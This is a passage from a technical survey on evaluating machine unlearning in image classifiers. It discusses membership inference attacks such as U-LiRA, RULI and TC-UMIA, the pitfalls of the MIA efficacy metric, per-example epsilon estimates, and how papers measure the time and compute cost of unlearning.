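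Small departures from 50% are often noise. With 100 forget images and 100 test images, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a single score of 54% is weak evidence that the attacker does better than chance. In the running example, with 2,500 of each, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

Hayes and colleagues applied this attack to ResNet-18 models trained on half of CIFAR-10. Each model had to forget 200 images from one class. The attack's average accuracy across thousands of models was over 78% before unlearning and below 55% after SCRUB or ℓ1-sparse unlearning.

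A score near 50% shows that this particular attacker failed, and attacks fitted to each example often do better. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns that a good average can hide leakage from individual images. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) defends attacks that need little compute, citing published experiments in which they generally ranked methods in the same order as a stronger attack. That may justify using them to compare two versions of a method, but not to claim that the data is safe. A network so damaged that it gives every image the same output also scores 50%.

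Papers that train the attacker on retained and test images usually report *MIA efficacy*, the share of the forget set that the rule labels as unseen:

$$\text{MIA efficacy}=100\cdot\frac{\left|\{x\in D_f:h(x)=0\}\right|}{|D_f|}.$$

*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* treats privacy protection as stronger when the attacker labels more of the forget images as unseen. A target of 100% seems natural, since these images are supposed to look unseen. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) instead reports the share labelled as training data and treats lower as better. The two shares add up to 100%, so both measures have the same problem.

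The attacker makes many mistakes on unseen images. Suppose it labels all the retained images as training data, but also gives that label to 80 of every 100 test images because the network is very confident about those too. Its accuracy averages 60% across the two groups. A retrained model treats a random forget set much like test data, so the attacker labels about 80% of the forget set as training data. The retrained model's MIA efficacy is therefore about 20%, although it has never seen any of those images.

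The target for MIA efficacy is therefore the retrained model's score. Under random forgetting, the share of test images that the rule labels as unseen roughly approximates this score and can be calculated without retraining.

Cheng and colleagues want performance on the forget set to be as low as possible, so they have a reason to prefer scores above the retrained model's. But such a score no longer measures how well unlearning has hidden the deleted images.

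### Five signals from the same models

MUBox, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, shows how much the result depends on the number the attacker looks at. It covers 23 unlearning methods and six deletion tasks, and runs each method with the settings from its original paper. For every model it reports MIA efficacy with five signals:

- *Correctness* is whether the predicted class is right.
- *Confidence* is the probability of the correct class.
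- *Entropy*, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities $p_k$ over the classes. It is low when one class gets nearly all the probability, even if that class is wrong.
- *Modified entropy* also uses the true label, so that a confident wrong answer gets a high value instead of a low one.
- *Full probabilities* are the whole list of class probabilities.

In one task, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 must forget 1,000 of the 5,000 images in a single class. The table gives MIA efficacy for some of the methods, with forget accuracy for comparison. "First-order" is a simple gradient-based update.

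| Model | Forget accuracy | Correctness | Confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy | Full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Retrained | 93.4 | 6.6 | 13.7 | 18.8 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| First-order | 97.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 17.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| SCRUB | 100.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Bad Teacher | 100.0 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 92.8 |
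| SalUn | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

The retrained model scores only 6.6%, 13.7% and 18.8% on correctness, confidence and entropy because it has learned the class from the other 4,000 images and classifies most of the deleted ones easily. These low scores show that the attacker is weak and that 100% is the wrong target, not that the retrained model is faulty. Li and colleagues instead conclude that these signals cannot reliably show how effective retraining is, and say that effective unlearning should give a higher value.

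Ranking by the highest score would put SalUn and Bad Teacher far above retraining on confidence and entropy, and below it on correctness. SalUn's confidence score differs from retraining's by 85.6 points, while that of the original model, which has forgotten nothing, differs by 13.1. First-order is within about five points of retraining on correctness, confidence and entropy, but ranking by the highest score would put it well below SalUn on the last two.

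When Li and colleagues chose the 1,000 training images with the highest loss under the original model, entropy ranked the original and retrained models in the wrong order, with scores of 100% and 60.4%. By the "higher is better" rule, this would mean that retraining without the images made the model remember them more. Modified entropy also gave the original model the higher score, while the other three signals still gave the retrained model the higher score.

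High scores can also come from damage to the model. When amnesiac unlearning was applied to 1,000 images drawn from all ten classes, it scored 64.3% on confidence, compared with 19.0% for the retrained model, but its test accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.7%. Its retain accuracy was only 71.5%, close to its test accuracy, so retained and test images were hard to tell apart and the attacker had little to learn from.

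The correctness score gives the same information as forget accuracy. An attacker who sees only whether each prediction is right will normally label right answers as training data and wrong answers as unseen. The share of the forget set labelled unseen is then 100% minus forget accuracy. The retrained model in the table, for example, has a forget accuracy of 93.4% and a correctness score of 6.6%. When a paper reports both figures, their agreement is not extra evidence of forgetting.

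Nearly all the results in MUBox follow this identity to within half a point. An exception is L-CODEC, a method that updates selected weights, which has a forget accuracy of 22.5% on this task but a correctness score of 13.2%. An attacker that knows only whether each prediction is right has four possible rules, which would score 0%, 22.5%, 77.5% or 100% on that model. The reported score is none of these, so it is probably an error or comes from a different run.

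In the table, attacks using modified entropy or full probabilities wrongly label every forget image as unseen by the original model, which had trained on all of them. Li and colleagues advise against using either signal for this task. When the forget images came from all ten classes, the attacks labelled a more plausible 11.9% and 0.1% as unseen by the original model, respectively.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, found similar instability in networks after removing most of the weights. They varied the ratio of retained to test images used to train the attacker, keeping it close to one. The correctness score stayed constant over a range of ratios, then jumped to 0% or 100%. With the other four signals, they could obtain almost any score between those extremes.

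This can happen when the attack is based on correctness. Suppose a model is right on all of 1,000 retained images and on 93% of 1,000 test images. More right answers then come from retained images (1,000) than from test images (930), so the rule with the fewest errors labels right answers as training data. Adding 80 test images at the same accuracy raises the number of right answers on test images to about 1,004. Most right answers now come from test images, so the best rule labels every image as unseen, and MIA efficacy rises to 100% although the model has not changed.

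Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attack is too fragile for evaluating unlearning. Their results are a strong reason not to report MIA efficacy on its own, but making the group sizes exactly equal would prevent the jump in this example. Authors could also report how accurately the attacker separates retained from test images it has not trained on. If that accuracy is close to 50%, the attacker's classifications of the forget set mean very little.

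### When uncertainty reveals the deletion

In the table, the SalUn model still classifies all 1,000 forget images correctly, but the confidence rule labels 99.3% of them as unseen. This can happen if the correct class is still the most likely one but has a much lower probability than before. The training targets make this plausible, because SalUn's random labels and Bad Teacher's untrained teacher both push the model towards low confidence on images that a retrained model would mostly classify confidently.

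That uncertainty can reveal which images the owner deleted. This is called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house drew far more attention to it. A good classifier should be confident about a clear, ordinary photograph. If the model is uncertain about one such photograph but not about similar ones, the photograph was probably in the training data and somebody asked for its removal.

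Suppose, using the table's figures, that 99.3% of deleted images fall below some confidence threshold, but only 13.7% of comparable images that the model never saw do. Confidence below the threshold then multiplies the odds that an image was deleted by about seven. An attacker who labelled every image below the threshold as deleted would be right on 99.3% of the deleted images and 86.3% of the others, an attack accuracy of about 93%. The same model would therefore score almost perfectly on MIA efficacy, if higher is better, and very badly on attack accuracy, where the target is 50%.

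This calculation assumes that SalUn is about as confident on unseen images of the class as a retrained model would be. SalUn may instead have lowered confidence on the whole class, which would make the deleted images stand out less. Comparing the deleted images with test images of the same class would show whether it did, and Hayes and colleagues use same-class test images in their attack.

The effect also depends on which images the model has to forget. With 1,000 images from all ten classes, SalUn scored 15.0% on confidence and 17.7% on entropy, close to the retrained model's 19.0% and 23.5%. With the 1,000 lowest-loss images, it scored 53.2% and 75.6%, compared with 12.1% and 15.5% for the retrained model. Those images are easy for any good model, so uncertainty about them is especially noticeable.

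Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, make a more general version of the argument. Training an attacker on members and non-members of the training data assumes that forgotten images will look like one or the other, but unlearning can make them look like neither. Sun and colleagues derive an upper limit on the attacker's error that grows with the mismatch between the data it learned from and the forgotten images, and conclude that a failed attack does not imply forgetting. The conclusion seems right, though the limit shows only that the error could be larger, not that it must be.

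Their alternative needs no trained attacker. It treats the features of the forget set as a mixture,

$$\mathcal{F}_u\approx(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{F}_m+\rho\,\mathcal{F}_n,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_m$ and $\mathcal{F}_n$ are the distributions of features for members and non-members, and estimates the share $\rho$ that looks like non-members. Repeating the estimate on random resamples of the forget set gives a range for it. This avoids the cost of shadow models, but a mixture of members and non-members has no component for images that resemble neither. A high $\rho$ is therefore reassuring only if the mixture also fits the forget set well.

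One practical precaution is to measure the attack after every epoch of unlearning, as Tsiolakis and colleagues do, because comparing the model only before and after can miss the point at which unlearning should have stopped. SCRUB+R returns to an earlier saved model for a similar purpose, but it uses error on the forget set instead of an attack.

### Deleting a whole class

Basaran and colleagues leave out the attack when they delete an entire CIFAR-10 class. The attack compares forget images with test images. If the forget set is all airplanes and the test images are mostly other things, even a retrained model will give the two groups very different outputs, because it has never learned to recognise an airplane. The attacker can then tell the two groups apart without detecting any trace of the deleted images, so 50% is no longer the target.

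The weakness of MIA efficacy here is different: a high score is easy to reach. *Deep Unlearning* (2023), which trains its attacker on the remaining classes, reports a score near 0% for the original model and 100% for the retrained one, so higher is better in this case. But a model that never predicts the deleted class can also score high, because it gives that class a low probability on every image. In MUBox's version of the task, L-CODEC and another method, GKT, both scored 100% on correctness and confidence, although their test accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

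Entropy is more informative in that experiment because the retrained model scored 62.4% instead of 100%. The model has to assign each image of the deleted class to another class, and is often confident enough for the attacker to classify the image as training data. SCRUB scored 57.4%, reasonably close to retraining, while SalUn scored 100% and was again too uncertain.

A fairer attack under class forgetting would compare the deleted training images with *test* images of the deleted class. A retrained model has seen neither group, so the target returns to 50%. Any difference the attacker finds is then between images the original model trained on and similar images it did not train on.

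## Membership inference fitted to each example

A population attack applies the same rule to every image, even though some are easier to classify than others. A network may be 99% confident about a clear photograph of a dog that it has never seen, and only 82% confident about an odd one that it trained on. An attacker with a threshold of 90% would get both wrong. A per-example attack avoids this by estimating what confidence to expect for each image.

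### How U-LiRA works

Hayes and colleagues adapted their attack, U-LiRA, from the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. LiRA compares models that trained on an image with models that did not. U-LiRA adds unlearning to the comparison. For one image, the attack has five steps:

1. Draw a training set that includes the image, train a shadow model on it, and apply the unlearning method to forget the image. Repeat this with many training sets.
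2. Train a second group of shadow models on the same training sets without the image.
3. Record each shadow model's confidence $p$ in the correct class and convert it to a logit, $\phi(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the logits from the models that unlearned the image, and another to the logits from the models that never saw it.
5. Compute the logit $o$ for the model under attack and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

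$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each curve's mean and standard deviation, with $u$ for "unlearned" and $n$ for "never seen". If $\Lambda$ is above 1, the attacker concludes that the image was in the original training data. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the image was in that data with probability $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$. Successful unlearning would bring this probability to one half for every forgotten image.

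Taking the logit spreads out confidences that would otherwise bunch together near 1. For example, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The transformation also makes their distribution closer to a Gaussian.

Models that never saw the odd photograph of a dog might have a mean logit of 0 (50% confidence), and models that unlearned it a mean of 2 (88%), both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model under attack is 82% confident (a logit of about 1.5), the "unlearned" curve has a height of 0.35 at that point and the "never seen" curve 0.13, so $\Lambda$ is about 2.7 and the probability that the model once trained on the photograph is 73%. The clear photograph would have its own pair of curves, and 99% confidence might be normal for a model that had never seen it.

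A likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test between two known distributions (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). U-LiRA only approximates that test because it reduces each network to one number per image, assumes those numbers follow Gaussian distributions, and estimates the distributions from a limited number of models.

### The test on 10,240 unlearned models

Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on the same unlearned models as the population attack described earlier. They had trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then unlearned 40 different forget sets separately from each model, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Each forget set contained 200 dog images. Half of the unlearned models served as shadow models and half as targets. For each dog image, the attack used 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

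Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the population attack performed about equally well. After SCRUB or ℓ1-sparse unlearning, when the population attack scored below 55%, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For instance, if the population attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. U-LiRA did better even though it learned only from other models, while the population attack learned from the outputs of the model under attack.

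This changed how unlearning was evaluated, because many earlier papers had treated a failed population attack as evidence of privacy. However, the unlearning methods ranked in a similar order under both attacks.

The amount of leakage probably depends on how these models were trained. Each had half the data and none of the usual random flips and crops, so they reached only 73% accuracy on test images. Models trained this way tend to memorise more of their training images, which makes membership easier to detect.

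The results also varied widely between images. With every method tested, the attacker became more confident about some of the forgotten images after unlearning. One reason is that images are forgotten at different speeds, while a method has to stop at one point for all of them. SCRUB's stopping rule uses average accuracy on the forget set. When that average is right, the model may still remember some images and have over-forgotten others, leaving them with a suspiciously high loss.

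An obvious remedy is to decide separately for each example when to stop unlearning it. Hayes and colleagues tried this on a language model that had memorised 100 random strings. At each step, they left out any string whose probability under the model was already lower than under models that had never been trained on it. Many of those strings kept getting less likely anyway, probably because unlearning the others lowered the probability of all random strings. U-LiRA's accuracy was still over 75% at the end.

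U-LiRA's result for an example can also vary by chance. In one test, 100 target models had unlearned the same dog image and differed only in the order of their training batches. U-LiRA gave an average probability above 0.9 that the image had been in the training data, but for ten of the models it wrongly labelled the image as never seen. Testing a single unlearned model could therefore make a vulnerable image look safe.

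### From error rates to ε

The 2023 NeurIPS competition also used per-example attacks, but expressed the result as an estimate of ε. With $A$ for training and $U$ for unlearning, as before, Triantafillou and colleagues call $U$ *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus D_f)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U(A(D))\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Exact unlearning is the case where ε and δ are both zero. With ε = ln 2 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than twice as likely under one procedure as under the other. A small positive δ allows rare exceptions.

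Nobody can check every set $R$, but any attack that tries to tell the two kinds of model apart provides one. Let $R$ be the models that the attack labels "retrained". Write FPR for the share of unlearned models that it wrongly labels "retrained", and FNR for the share of retrained models that it wrongly labels "unlearned". The inequality then becomes $1-\mathrm{FNR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$. The swapped version, applied to the models labelled "unlearned", gives $1-\mathrm{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR}+\delta$. Solving both for ε and taking the larger result gives the competition's estimate:

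$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

Suppose δ = 0, FPR = 0.1 and FNR = 0.2. The two terms are ln(0.9/0.2) = ln 4.5, about 1.50, and ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8, about 2.08. The estimate is the larger term, 2.08. It reflects a ratio of eight, because the attack labels 80% of retrained models "retrained" but 10% of unlearned ones. An attack that guesses at random, with both rates at 0.5, gives an estimate of zero.

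The organisers made this estimate separately for every image in the forget set. They collected the image's logit from several hundred unlearned models and the same number of retrained ones, then tried many rules to separate the two groups and kept the one that gave the highest ε. Some rules used a single threshold. Others used two and assigned everything between them to the more concentrated group. Two thresholds are needed when, for example, unlearned models all give an image nearly the same confidence, while the confidence of retrained models varies widely above and below that value.

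The number of models limits how much leakage the estimate can show. With 1,024 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/1,024, so no finite estimate can exceed ln 1,024, about 6.9. If a rule made no errors, the organisers set ε to infinity. If only one of its two error rates was zero, they discarded the rule because they assumed the zero came from having too few models.

To turn these estimates into a *forgetting score*, the organisers gave each image points according to its ε and averaged the points over the forget set:

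$$\mathcal F=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\frac{2}{2^{\,n(x)}},\qquad n(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{\hat\varepsilon(x)}{0.5}\right\rfloor.$$

Each increase of 0.5 in ε halves the points. An image with an ε of 0.3 gets 2 points, one with 0.9 gets 1, and the worked example's 2.08 gets 0.125. (The report also describes the bins as numbered from 1, which would halve every score but leave the ranking unchanged.) The competition then adjusted this figure for lost accuracy to produce the final score.

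Because the score is an average, it can hide severe leakage. If every image has an ε of 0.9, the score is 1. If half the images have an ε of 0.3 and the other half have an ε of 6, the score is also almost exactly 1, although an attacker could easily recognise half of the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the worst image instead, but many methods were hard to tell apart by their worst cases. Publishing the full distribution of ε alongside the score would reveal such leakage. Their distributions show that some images were hard for all twelve methods they examined, while others were hard for only some.

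### Vulnerable images and two kinds of test

Both experiments used forget sets selected without regard to how vulnerable each image was. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* argues that this underestimates the risk, because most images are hard to attack even before unlearning. A preliminary LiRA attack identified only 627 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images (about 2.5%) as highly memorised, and about 10% of images on CIFAR-100. The paper's attack, RULI, focuses on these highly memorised images.

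RULI also separates two questions that are easy to confuse:

- Its *privacy* test asks whether someone with only the unlearned model can tell a forgotten image from one that was never in the training data.
- Its *efficacy* test asks whether the unlearned model treats a forgotten image as a retrained model would. An auditor could run this test, but an outside attacker could not, because it needs outputs from models that have not been through unlearning.

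Unlearning also changes a model's outputs on images it was never trained on, so the privacy test should use models that never trained on the image but have unlearned something else as the comparison. The paper criticises U-LiRA for using retrained models instead. Hayes and colleagues do describe the algorithm that way, but in their main experiment the models that never trained on an image seem to come from the same pool of unlearned models, so the criticism may not apply to their results.

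The table gives privacy results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the share of forgotten images that the attacker identifies when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of images the model never saw. Random guessing would identify 1%. This measure can detect an attacker who is reliable about a few images but wrong about most, whom average accuracy would miss.

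| Unlearning method | Images attacked | Attack | Attack accuracy | Identified at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Random, one class | U-LiRA | 53.75 | 1.13 |
| SCRUB | Random, one class | RULI | 53.32 | 1.7 |
| SCRUB | Vulnerable | U-LiRA | 62.8 | 8.6 |
| SCRUB | Vulnerable | RULI | 65.5 | 11.8 |
| ℓ1-sparse | Random, one class | U-LiRA | 50.2 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1-sparse | Random, one class | RULI | 51.73 | 1.37 |
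| ℓ1-sparse | Vulnerable | U-LiRA | 55.7 | 1.6 |
| ℓ1-sparse | Vulnerable | RULI | 54.4 | 1.4 |

Most of the increase comes from the choice of images. For SCRUB, switching U-LiRA to vulnerable images raised the value in the last column from 1.13% to 8.6%, and switching to RULI as well added about three percentage points. Against ℓ1-sparse unlearning, RULI did slightly worse than U-LiRA on the same vulnerable images.

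The forget set in these tests mixed vulnerable images with well-protected ones. In a separate single run, RULI's accuracy against SCRUB was 54.5% when the forget set held only vulnerable images and 68.27% when it held both kinds. This may be because each update averages over a batch, so the well-protected images weaken the updates needed to forget the vulnerable ones, but the paper leaves that question to future work. Real deletion requests would presumably include both kinds.

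ℓ1-sparse unlearning is clearly better than SCRUB on privacy but worse on the efficacy test. On the mixed forget set, the efficacy test identified 23.3% of images at a 1% false positive rate for ℓ1-sparse unlearning, compared with 8.8% for SCRUB. So even when it is hard to tell which images a model has forgotten, the model can still behave very differently from a retrained one.

A related experiment, which left some of the vulnerable images in the retain set, suggests how this happens. A retrained model classified 96.19% of these images correctly, the SCRUB model 70.10% and the ℓ1-sparse model only 45.10%. Yet the ℓ1-sparse model's accuracy on the whole retain set was 94.84%. The sparsity penalty seems to make the model forget memorised images in general, whether or not anyone asked to delete them.

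### Leakage from retained images

Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who did not ask for deletion. Carlini and colleagues had already found that, in ordinary training, removing the most vulnerable examples and retraining made other, previously safe examples vulnerable, an effect they described as a "privacy onion". Hayes and colleagues looked for a similar effect by running U-LiRA on retained dog images before and after unlearning. The attacker became more confident about over half of them with SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, and about nearly 70% with NegGrad+. Many methods fine-tune on the retain set, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise it.

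If unlearning only shifted each image's score slightly at random, about half of the scores would rise, so a rise in over half of them is not strong evidence. NegGrad+'s 70% is harder to explain by random shifts, but the size of each increase also matters.

Hayes and colleagues also tried a three-way version of U-LiRA that sorts images into forgotten, retained and never seen. It was at least as accurate as the two-way version, because retained images were easy to recognise. Most mistakes were between forgotten and never-seen images.

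*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) studied the same three groups with a population attack called TC-UMIA. Its attacker can query the model both before and after unlearning, as a customer of an online service might. A small classifier then assigns each image to a group based on the model's confidence in the correct class before and after unlearning. The table shows the percentage of retained CIFAR-10 images that attacks on a ResNet-18 correctly labelled as training data. The two middle columns come from ML-Leaks, an older attack that uses one model at a time.

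| Unlearning method | ML-Leaks, original model | ML-Leaks, after unlearning | TC-UMIA, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 80.27 | 92.87 | 96.13 |
| SISA | 72.89 | 79.52 | 84.35 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 81.33 | 84.13 | 88.33 |
| SCRUB | 80.60 | 87.65 | 89.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 79.13 | 88.00 | 92.40 |

Exposure rose in every row, but it rose most after full retraining, so approximate methods alone cannot explain the increase. (Another table in the paper gives 90.87% instead of 92.87% for the retrained model.) Judged against the retrained model, SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning expose retained images less than they should.

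These percentages also leave out false alarms. An attacker who labelled every image as training data would score 100%, so part of the increase could come from labelling more images as training data overall. Fu and colleagues also report accuracy over all three groups, which accounts for such mistakes. On CIFAR-100, TC-UMIA sorted about 80% of images correctly after retraining, 80% after ℓ1-sparse unlearning and 74% after SCRUB, where guessing would give about 33%. Overfitting made a large difference on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 37.5% when neither model overfitted much and 53.4% when both did.

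The high score for retraining shows that no unlearning method can fully protect against someone who has the old model. The differences between the old and new models reveal information about the deleted images, even if the new model contains no trace of them. The target for TC-UMIA is therefore the retrained model's score, as it is for MIA efficacy.

TC-UMIA was less accurate against SCRUB than against ℓ1-sparse unlearning on all three datasets in the main comparison, which reverses RULI's privacy ranking of the two methods. The two attacks assume different access and target different images, so the rankings don't contradict each other. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, warn that researchers usually test new attacks in their own settings, which can make each attack look better than its predecessors.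 Their survey also covers attackers who request particular deletions to expose people whose data remains.

### What a failed attack rules out

Like a failed population attack, a failed per-example attack shows only that this attacker found nothing. The estimate of ε is similarly limited because, apart from sampling error, each attack gives only a *lower* bound on the true ε, which a better rule could raise.

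Even U-LiRA can miss a difference in the logits it uses, because it fits Gaussian curves to them. For one forgotten CIFAR-10 image, Hayes and colleagues found that the logits had a skewed distribution with a long tail. U-LiRA's accuracy was 50.1% with Gaussian curves, no better than guessing, and 55.6% with kernel density estimates (flexible curves that follow the data, which RULI also uses). In an artificial example where the unlearned models' logits formed two separate peaks, the same change raised accuracy from about 58% to nearly 80%.

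U-LiRA uses only the probability of the correct class, but other attacks find leakage in other outputs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, studied class forgetting and found that a ResNet-18 retrained without CIFAR-10's automobiles labels most automobiles as trucks. Their attack therefore trains a simple classifier to recognise trucks from the model's truck score alone, then measures the share of automobiles it classifies as trucks. That share was 90.10% for the retrained models, 76.65% for fine-tuning, 35.18% for random relabelling, 10.95% for ℓ1-sparse unlearning, 9.74% for SCRUB and 6.51% for SalUn. Most methods had suppressed the automobile class without reproducing a retrained model's mistakes. The attack also takes little compute because it needs only one retrained model.

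### The expense of strong attacks

Most per-example attacks are far more expensive. Triantafillou and colleagues compared four ways of producing the models for their ε estimates. In each, they calculated the forgetting score 20 times to see how much it varied, using 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models each time. The variants differ in how many models they reuse:

| Variant | Original models to train | Retrained models to train |
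|---|---|---|
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Repeated random draws from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| One set of models, new unlearning runs | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| A single original model, new unlearning runs | 1 | 1,024 |

The competition used the arrangement that needed the least compute, with one original model, 512 unlearning runs and 512 retrained models. The ranking of the leading methods was the same under the first three variants. One entry, Fanchuan, scored too low when all runs started from a single original model. That method adds no random noise, so its unlearned models may have been too alike to represent the full range of models it can produce. Testing the attack on different models from those used to choose its thresholds raised the scores somewhat but did not change the ranking.

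Cutting the number of trained models from 40,960 to 2,048 reduces computation without changing the ranking. However, all four variants use the same attack, so their agreement does not show whether a different attack would produce the same ranking. When Triantafillou and colleagues tried a simple population attack, it ranked the methods differently, although the results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

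A more efficient attack can also reduce the compute needed. For 1,200 target images, *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* estimates that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much compute as training one shadow model, and RULI takes 36 times as much. The RULI figure seems to be based on 30 shadow models, each needing 1.2 times the usual compute. The experiments used 90, which would raise the figure to about 108 times, still well below U-LiRA.

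Repeating this test for each deletion request would be impractical because, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, approximate unlearning loses its purpose if checking it takes more computing than retraining. Researchers could instead test a method thoroughly once and rely on that result, but only if the method's performance carries over to new data. The evidence for this is mixed. When Triantafillou's team moved the methods from faces to handwritten characters with little retuning, some of the leading entries still beat the older methods and others did not. Both that study and the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayes and colleagues used only ResNet-18, so they give no direct evidence that the same rankings would hold for an MLP or a VGG network.

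## Time, memory and other costs

Retraining from scratch is always an option, so an approximate method is worth using only if it costs less. The usual measure is *speed-up*:

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{\text{time to retrain}}{\text{time to unlearn}}.$$

A speed-up of 1 means no saving, and a method that scores below 1 is slower than retraining.

Many papers instead report "run-time efficiency" (RTE), a term that has at least three meanings. Cadet and colleagues use it for speed-up as defined above. Li and colleagues use it for the inverse, unlearning time divided by retraining time, so lower is better. Jia and colleagues and Fan and colleagues use it for the raw time in minutes. An RTE of 5 could mean that a method is five times faster than retraining, takes five times as long, or takes five minutes.

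A large difference in speed-up can also mean a small difference in time saved. A method that is 10 times faster than retraining saves 90% of the retraining time, and one that is 100 times faster saves 99%. The second method is ten times faster than the first but saves only another 9% of the retraining time.

A full account of cost would include:

- the time the unlearning method takes to run;
- any preparation during the original training, such as recording weight updates;
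- storage for checkpoints or gradients, and the memory needed while the method runs;
- continued access to the retain set;
- the search for good settings;
- the cost of handling further requests later.

Most papers report only the first.

### What the timer measures

Wall-clock time depends on the machine. Cadet and colleagues timed their methods on an Nvidia L4 GPU and Li and colleagues ran theirs on V100s, so their times in seconds would not be comparable. Speed-up over retraining removes part of this difference because both times come from the same machine. But it still depends on the GPU, since a method that spends most of its time loading images gains little from a faster one, while retraining may gain a lot.

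Other jobs running on the same machine also affect measured times. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports that retraining on CIFAR-10 took 485 seconds and its proposed method took 58 seconds, a speed-up of 8.4. It describes these timings as indicative only, because the experiments ran three jobs at once on one GPU and the standard deviations were between 21% and 72% of the mean. The timings show that UNSIR, at 5.1 seconds, was much faster than the proposed method, but they vary too much to rank two methods that differ by 20%.

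Timers can also cover different work. In *Unmerge* (2026), the competing methods' timers included a check on the test set after every epoch, while the proposed method's timer stopped before evaluation. The checks added 7.2 seconds over ten epochs, which was under 7% of SalUn's time but about a third of NegGrad+'s. On one task, removing them cut NegGrad+'s time from 23.9 to 16.7 seconds. *Unmerge* discloses this difference and gives the corrected comparison. *GROM* (2026), a paper on language models, has a clear timing rule that image papers could copy. For gradient-based methods, its timer starts just before the first unlearning step and stops after the last, which excludes loading the model, preparing the data and the final evaluation.

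### Counting steps and operations

Counting the images a method processes avoids most of these problems. In the running example, retraining for 182 epochs on 45,000 images processes 8.19 million images. Fine-tuning for ten epochs processes 450,000, so its speed-up should be about 18 on any hardware. Ten epochs of gradient ascent process only 50,000, because each epoch uses the forget set instead of the retain set. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* therefore advises reading the number of steps together with the dataset that determines the schedule.

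Steps can also differ in how much compute they take. The same paper separates the compute for a gradient update, $C_G$, from that for a forward pass without gradients, $C_F$. If a student network learns from two frozen teachers, each step takes about $C_G+2C_F$. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so $C_G$ is about $3C_F$, and a step with two teachers takes about two-thirds more compute than a fine-tuning step.

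Counting gradient steps on training images understates the computation needed by methods that use few or none. *Unmerge* never computes a gradient for a training image, so its count would be zero. It spends over 95% of its running time passing the forget and retain sets through the network and processing the results.

Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications, measure all this work in one unit. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports total FLOPs alongside processor time over a series of deletions, and includes steps the algorithm tried and then rejected. FLOPs don't capture time spent waiting for data, so it makes sense to report both.

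*SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing image unlearning, also measures memory and the average share of the GPU's computing capacity in use. Memory matters for methods such as SCRUB, which has to hold a teacher and a student model at the same time. GPU use is harder to interpret. *SUPREME* treats lower use as more efficient, but use also falls when the GPU is waiting for images, even though the job still occupies it.

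### How long the baseline runs

Speed-up depends as much on the retraining run as on the unlearning method. The table gives the speed-ups Cadet and colleagues measured for ResNet-18 with a random forget set of 10%. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, FashionMNIST of small pictures of clothing, and UTKFace of faces labelled by age group.

| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | UTKFace |
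|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Epochs of retraining* | *50* | *50* | *182* | *182* | *50* |
| Convolution Transpose | 5.83 | 4.47 | 17.49 | 11.82 | 13.34 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 4.29 | 3.32 | 6.80 | 4.49 | 7.57 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.07 | 4.29 | 8.15 | 5.16 | 5.78 |
| Random relabelling | 8.55 | 24.85 | 5.52 | 3.67 | 12.05 |
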